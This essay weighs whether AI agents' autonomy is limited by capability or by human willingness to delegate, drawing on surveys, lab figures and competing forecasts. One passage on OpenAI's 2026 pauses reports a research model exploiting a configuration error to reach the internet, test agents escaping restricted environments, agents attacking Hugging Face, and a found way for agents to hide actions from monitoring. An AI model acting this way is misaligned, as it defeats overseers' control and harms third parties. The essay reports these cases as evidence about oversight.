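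*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), a study that tests models on realistic tasks, takes the step limits as evidence that models are not yet reliable enough to work alone for longer. The builders' own priorities support this reading. But Pan and colleagues describe the limits as deliberate choices by organisations to give up some capability for control. We can't tell from the number of steps whether the caution behind a ten-step limit is justified, though it may well be.

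To know that, the teams would need to compare their agent's success rate with the rate their task requires. Most could not do this precisely, because 15 of the 20 teams interviewed had no formal benchmark and relied on evidence such as user feedback and comparisons between versions. Programmers can quickly test whether code works, but the team with the insurance agent may learn of a mistake only when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's treatment. Such a team mainly lacks evidence of how often its agent fails. A better model would not by itself provide that evidence, and a manager who trusted the agent more without it would only be guessing.

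The survey probably makes technical problems look more important than they are across the economy. Its respondents are agent developers, and a company lawyer might have ranked compliance first. Pan and colleagues also left out systems that never reached a trial, including any that a legal department had stopped before then. They recruited partly through their own professional networks, and they present the results as an account of how leading teams work, not as estimates for all agents.

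### The laboratories as their own customers

A lack of permission should limit agents less in AI laboratories than in most other workplaces. Laboratory employees know the agents well, have early access to the newest models and don't need to persuade a distant executive to buy them. If agents there still can't do most of the work alone, ignorance and slow procurement are unlikely to be the reason.

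Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, though, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. At OpenAI, where almost everyone uses agents, the agents still failed or needed help on about two-thirds of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Both companies have strong commercial reasons to automate research, so these figures suggest that capability still limits much of the longer work. The speed of Anthropic's increase also supports this conclusion, since its employees were already keen users in February.

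But the laboratories are not fully willing to delegate. OpenAI cut off its most capable systems' internet access after security incidents, which limits how much research they can do alone, no matter how able they are. The laboratories' results also won't fully apply to other firms. A laboratory trains its agents on work like its own, so they may be more able there than at a law firm. If a law firm gives its agents much less autonomy than OpenAI does, part of the difference may come from ability rather than from permission, cost or old software.

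### An experiment that changes both

A company like Anthropic or Cursor could learn more from an experiment than from any of these records. It would randomly assign each user to an older or a newer model and, separately, to a default setting that requires approval or one that doesn't. Users could still change the setting, so the experiment would test the effect of the default without forcing anyone to delegate.

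The company should not tell users which model they have, because the name alone might change what they expect. The same automatic safety check should run in all four groups, so that switching off the prompts doesn't also change the agent's reliability. The company should also confirm that the newer model does better in the product itself. One team told Pan and colleagues that it kept older models running alongside newer ones because upgrades broke its agent.

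The main measurement should be how much work the agent does before a person steps in or the work goes wrong, whichever comes first. The work should be measured by the time a human would need to do it, so that a faster model doesn't appear less autonomous. Hired programmers could check a random sample of jobs to find where the agent went wrong. The table gives invented results, in minutes of human work per job.

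| Older model, asks | Newer model, asks | Older model, doesn't ask | Newer model, doesn't ask | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 | Permission was the limit |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 | Ability was the limit |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | Both were limits, and relaxing one alone did nothing |
| 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | The factors multiply, so there was no single limit |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Something else was the limit, such as short jobs or missing access |

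Averages can hide differences between users. If permission limits half of the users and ability limits the other half, the four averages are 20, 30, 30 and 40 minutes. The two factors then seem to add together, even though each user has only one limit. The company should therefore compare users and kinds of task as well as the overall averages, and it could sort the users and tasks by why their runs ended.

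The timing of the results would separate the short-term limit from the longer-term one. Suppose the newer model makes no difference to autonomy in the first week among users whose agent asks for approval by default. By the eighth week, though, they have switched off many of the prompts, while users of the older model haven't. That would mean permission was the limit at first, and people relaxed it because they saw a better record. If users of the older model who started without prompts have gone back to approving each step by the eighth week, the default gave them more autonomy than the agent's reliability could sustain. An experiment that lasted only a few days would miss both changes.

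The company could also tell a random half of each group how often the agent succeeds at jobs like theirs. If that information alone made people let a good agent work longer without review, mistaken beliefs had been limiting its autonomy. If people kept reviewing an agent they knew was above their threshold, the reason would be a preference, or a downside of delegating that the threshold left out.

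A large developer would have enough data for the experiment. Each of the four groups needs about 100,000 turns, or 400,000 in all, to include 100 of the longest one in a thousand, and Anthropic drew on 500,000 sessions for a single chart in its February study. Outside researchers would need a developer's help. Safety is more of a constraint, since one group would have an older model and no permission prompts. The company might reasonably limit the experiment to projects where users can undo every change and the agent can't reach live customer systems. But people have the least reason to withhold permission on those projects, so the results could understate how much permission matters for a job like the programmer's payment library.

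## Whether forecasts based on one factor are confused

An experiment like this would show what limits agents today, but forecasters want to know what agents will do in one year or in twenty years. Many look at only one factor. Some extend a trend in what models can do, while others study how slowly firms adopted earlier technologies.

Leaving a factor out isn't always a mistake. A forecast of autonomy can reasonably do so if it meets at least one of four conditions:

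1. It is openly conditional, as in "if nobody slows development down, agents will be able to do this by 2028".
2. The omitted factor has slack for the whole period, so it never becomes the binding limit.
3. The omitted factor adjusts much faster than the other one, and so follows it closely.
4. It extends a past trend in autonomy itself and makes no claim about the cause.

A forecast that meets none of these is confused, because it treats one factor as settling something that depends on both.

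The condition about speed comes from a 1961 paper by Herbert Simon and Albert Ando. They imagined a building with well-insulated rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. The cubicles in a room soon reach the same temperature, while the rooms take much longer to even out. To predict next week's temperatures, one can therefore ignore the cubicles and track one temperature per room. Simon and Ando called such a system *nearly decomposable*.

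The error in a forecast of autonomy based on ability alone depends on how quickly people adjust what they permit. Suppose an agent's ability doubles every four months, and each week its users close a quarter of the gap between what they allow and what it can do. Permission then settles at k/(k + g) of ability, where k is the rate at which people close the gap and g is the growth rate of ability. This is about 88%, so the forecast would be only 14% too high. If people instead close a quarter of the gap each year, permission settles at about 12% of ability, and the forecast is about eight times the actual level. Autonomy would still end up doubling every four months, so the forecast would get the growth rate right despite overstating the level.

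A forecast that only extends a trend in autonomy can be wrong without being confused. Claude Code's longest turns grew from 25 minutes to 45 between late September 2025 and early January 2026. Someone who extended that trend would have predicted about 80 minutes by mid-April, but the figure started to fall in the second half of January, a change that could not have been predicted from the trend alone.

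### Extrapolating the time horizon

METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, puts the newer rate at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning is a sizable share of spending on computing power, presumably because that share can't keep growing so fast.

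The forecast depends heavily on which growth rate is used. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026. Two more years of growth would bring the horizon to about 130 hours (three weeks of a person's work) at the old rate, or 1,200 hours (seven months) at the new rate.

Both are legitimate forecasts of capability, conditional on METR's tasks, tools and success rate. It is a mistake to conclude from them alone that firms will leave agents alone with seven-month projects by 2028. That also depends on what firms will permit agents to do, and on whether they will accept failure half the time.

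Even as a forecast of capability, one curve covers only one kind of work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that, compared with METR's tasks, 50% horizons are around 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work. If those ratios held, a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of 240 hours on the first kind of work and four to six hours on the second.

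Easy checking also affects permission, since a firm can let software do the checking. Agents are therefore most advanced at some of the jobs that people have least reason to withhold from them. A forecaster who watches mainly these jobs may see capability and permission rise together and conclude that permission follows automatically. That could well be true for programming that software can check, but it would be a poor guide to medical or legal work, where a mistake may take months to be noticed.

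### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. It describes its August 2026 forecasts as "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". The forecasts therefore meet the first condition, and a pause that delayed everything by two years would not prove them wrong.

The definitions of the milestones make capability and willingness to delegate harder to separate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. This definition refers to a company's preference, but only in a forced choice between two workforces. A company could choose the AI and still have its researchers check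 every change it made.

Their methods also draw on more than capability. They once relied on METR's time horizon, but now consider it unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They prefer to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. They subtract one from the uplift and assume the remainder keeps doubling, so an uplift of 1.5 becomes 2, then 3, then 5. Another method uses revenue.

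Revenue depends on what customers are willing to buy, and uplift depends on how much engineers let the AI do. If every engineer started reviewing the AI's code twice, uplift would fall even though the model hadn't changed. Both figures therefore already reflect some willingness, and extrapolating either one means assuming that willingness will keep growing along with capability.

In November the group brought its forecasts forward sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". That milestone is roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

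The main reason for the change was a METR report on Anthropic, published on 5 November after an 11-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI itself contributed a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

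They then used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate "research taste", the AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate the uplift that engineers report | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Run their full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

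Only the research-taste row is close to a pure forecast of capability. The row on automation levels extends a trend in how people and AI divide the work at Anthropic, so it reflects both capability and willingness to delegate. That forecast is reasonable as long as nobody concludes that better models caused the whole trend.

The forecasts differ by more than a year, and they also change over time. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. For now, uncertainty about capability alone is large enough to hide an error of several months in assumptions about willingness.

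The November post's headline, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", leaves out the condition. To get from the conditional forecast to the headline, a reader needs the chance of a slowdown. In an invented example, the milestone has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 15% chance with one. If a slowdown is 30% likely, the overall chance is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 15% = 46.5%

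so "likely" has become slightly less likely than not. The forecast may also change the chance of a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues argue in the same post that a milestone so close makes it urgent to pause or slow frontier development. If they persuade the companies, their unconditional forecast should move later, while the conditional one stays where it is.

Other forecasters don't always state the condition. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He adds that the dates would be later if laboratories or governments limited the pace. It isn't clear whether his lower figure already accounts for such limits. If it does, his only disagreement with the AI Futures Project could be about what companies and governments will permit, rather than about the technology.

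### Whether laboratories escape the willingness limit

Forecasting AI research inside a laboratory may seem easier because the laboratory is the developer, the employer and the user at once, and needs nobody else's consent to let an agent run its experiments. If laboratories always let their agents do everything they were capable of, a forecaster could ignore permission because it would not limit the agents' autonomy.

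OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show otherwise. In August the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned training run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes this to the attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that the coming Astra model might cross OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. In September OpenAI stopped again after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the company resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October.

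The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If all progress had stopped on those days, the AI Futures Project's dates would have moved by less than a month, which is small compared with the roughly 16 months between the earliest and latest dates in the table.

The real delay was probably longer because the restrictions outlasted the pauses. OpenAI acknowledged that its higher security standards had caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. Help Net Security reported that a significant number of tasks were still waiting in mid-August for engineers to move them to secure environments. The new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that monitored models use, so a fixed supply leaves about 83% as much for the work itself.

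The caution seems to have been justified. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that before training resumed, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and according to OpenAI, some let agents escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

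These events are evidence against the assumption that permission rises with ability. OpenAI restricted its agents partly because they had become better at hacking. In that case permission, the factor that a forecast based only on ability omits, fell as ability rose.

The wording of a condition also matters. The August forecasts assumed development as fast as technically feasible, and an 11-day pause arguably violates that condition. The November forecasts exclude only a *substantial* deliberate slowdown, so they still apply despite a few such pauses. One could also argue that a secure environment is a technical requirement for running such models, so the time spent building it was not a slowdown. Forecasters who want to be held to a date should decide beforehand what counts as a slowdown.

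Anthropic's experience, by contrast, suggests that a laboratory can speed up a good deal without leaving its agents unreviewed, so the willingness limit need not slow AI research much at this stage. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that on 12 September, while METR was still measuring Anthropic's acceleration, the company's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. Most of the speed-up came from people using AI as a research assistant, and human researchers remained in control.

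Willingness to delegate could matter more later. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, yet progress had only about doubled. The reports came from informal polls and may be exaggerated, but something else may also be slowing the research, and human review is one candidate. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check whether human review is one. Once a company prefers to have no human researchers, it will have to decide whether it can accept research that no human reviews.

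### The expectation that change will take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that their argument holds even if progress in AI methods becomes arbitrarily fast. They are claiming that capability won't be the limiting factor at any point in that period, so their forecast meets the second condition and isn't confused, though it may be wrong.

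Their main historical example is electricity. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines, gave workers more freedom and changed how they hired and trained people, none of which anyone could have learned to do from a better dynamo.

Narayanan and Kapoor find an even longer lag in areas where mistakes are dangerous. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children. Most rely on decades-old statistical techniques, partly because institutions can't easily foresee how a more complex model will fail. To gain new knowledge about medicine or economic policy, AI would have to experiment on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that societies probably won't and shouldn't let such experiments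 multiply quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish methods, such as a new way to train models, from applications, which are products that work in a particular setting. Capability depends on the conditions of use, so a model that scores well on a bar exam but can't handle a real case lacks capability. Their forecast omits methods, but it still covers both capability and willingness, because it includes the reliability of applications and people's readiness to adopt them.

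In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. The slow course they describe for AI depends partly on regulators and firms choosing to keep people in control.

The most serious reply to the claim that capability can't remove the obstacles comes from *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay. It suggests that AI may be flexible enough to adapt to a job, whereas earlier technologies, such as the dynamo, forced people to reorganise jobs around them. A capable agent could therefore do much of the work needed to adopt it. At the large company in Amodei's example, it could rewrite the old software that checks code, set up 3,000 accounts and draft answers to the security team's questions.

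An agent couldn't do all the work of its own adoption. Somebody has to decide whether to accept its answers, and its claims about its own safety are poor evidence. Suppose adoption takes a firm 12 months, with eight for technical work and four for approval. An agent that does the technical work ten times as fast cuts the total to 4.8 months. Even an infinitely fast agent would leave the four months of approval, so capability can make adoption at most three times as fast unless approval also gets quicker. The reply is therefore strong only where the delay is mostly technical, rather than a matter of law or trust.

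*Lab vs. Life* also raises the possibility that bold firms will out-compete cautious ones, as Uber did by disregarding taxi laws. This could take years, but probably not decades. If bold firms start with 5% of a market and their sales grow by 40% a year relative to everyone else's, they reach half the market in just under nine years, or in a little over four if their relative sales double each year.

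Being too aggressive can also ruin a firm. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in self-driving cars the cautious company, Waymo, came out ahead. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety had a good deal to do with these failures. So competition favours firms that delegate more only where they can survive the mistakes. The threshold formula gives the same pattern for individual tasks.

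*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay from 2026, argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not AI, and that electricity may be the wrong comparison for a technology that can do the thinking itself. The first point is correct, but it doesn't refute the forecast, because autonomy depends on institutions as well as on AI. The essay also accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor might be completely right about how slowly AI will spread.

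Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve its own design, which is called recursive self-improvement. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is getting closer to this, though people still direct the work there.

### What adoption figures can show

Both sides cite figures on how fast people are adopting AI but interpret them in opposite ways. One study found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, which sounds fast, but Narayanan and Kapoor stress that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. If those adults were typical workers, they averaged between half an hour and three and a half hours of use in a 40-hour week.

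Those figures are more than two years old, and spending on AI has grown enormously since. But spending doesn't show how people use AI, and none of these numbers measures autonomy, since people can use AI heavily and still review all its work. The American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes as use. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before, and they presumably read the answer before acting on it.

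Slow adoption can also end quickly. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence of slow diffusion, but they also report that use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. Having to pick a model from a menu seems to have been a large part of the obstacle. A forecaster who had blamed slow-moving institutions and projected the 1% forward would have been badly wrong within weeks.

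### Treating today's limit as permanent

A forecast based on one factor can be right for a long time before it fails. Suppose a firm's agent can work for 30 minutes before it goes wrong, and the firm would let it run for 120, so capability is the limit. The time the agent can work doubles every four months, while the time the firm allows grows by 50% a year. A forecaster looks only at capability.

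| Month | Forecast (ability alone) | Time the firm allows | Actual autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 min | 120 min | 30 min |
| 4 | 60 min | 137 min | 60 min |
| 8 | 120 min | 157 min | 120 min |
| 12 | 240 min | 180 min | 180 min |
| 16 | 480 min | 206 min | 206 min |
| 24 | 1,920 min | 270 min | 270 min |

The forecast is exactly right for nearly ten months, which gives the forecaster good reason to trust the method. After two years it is seven times too high, because the factor the forecaster left out did not limit autonomy at first but later did. This happens even though nothing has gone wrong with the agent and the firm hasn't become more cautious.

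A sceptic making a forecast in month 12 can make the opposite mistake. Permission is now the limit and grows by 50% a year, so she projects that rate and ignores ability. If the agent stops improving that month, her forecast is right until the firm allows 240 minutes, about eight and a half months later, and too high after that.

Both forecasters could have avoided the error by asking when the two lines would cross, which requires only a rough estimate of the factor each left out. If the firm had initially allowed 100 or 150 minutes instead of 120, the crossing would have moved by less than two months.

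### A forecast with both factors

A better forecast names the task, the success rate, the date and who has to give permission. It then estimates each factor separately and states how they affect each other. For the programmer's kind of job, replacing a payment library in a medium-sized company, it might look like this, with invented probabilities:

- *Slowdown.* There is a 25% chance that a leading laboratory will stop training its most capable models for more than three months before the end of 2027.
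- *Capability.* Without such a stop, there is a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 agents with normal access will succeed at 95% of these jobs. With one, the chance is 30%.
- *Permission.* If agents reach that level, there is a 40% chance that by the end of 2028 companies will leave at least half of these jobs unreviewed. If agents don't reach it, there is a 5% chance that companies will do so anyway, because they overestimate the agents.

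The chance that agents become good enough is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 30%, or 52.5%. The chance that companies leave half the jobs unreviewed is then 0.525 × 40% + 0.475 × 5%, or about 23%. Someone who reported only the capability forecast would have said 60%.

The links affect how the forecast changes in response to news. Suppose an agent causes a serious accident in 2027, and the forecaster raises the chance of a stop to 50% and lowers the 40% to 25%. The final figure drops from 23% to 14%, partly because agents may improve more slowly and partly because companies trust them less. A fuller version would also account for agents improving through use, which matters more for hospitals than for programming.

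Asking experts these questions separately would also show what they disagree about. An engineer and a company lawyer might both give the final outcome a 20% chance, the engineer because she doubts that agents will be capable enough and the lawyer because he doubts that companies will delegate to them. A more capable model would then raise her forecast more than his.

A forecaster can also be right about capability and wrong about how people will respond to it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with Kokotajlo about most of what comes next, found the technical predictions in his 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* "eerily accurate". Its predictions about effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded. One essay is limited evidence, but it is a reason to trust him more on capability than on people's response to it.
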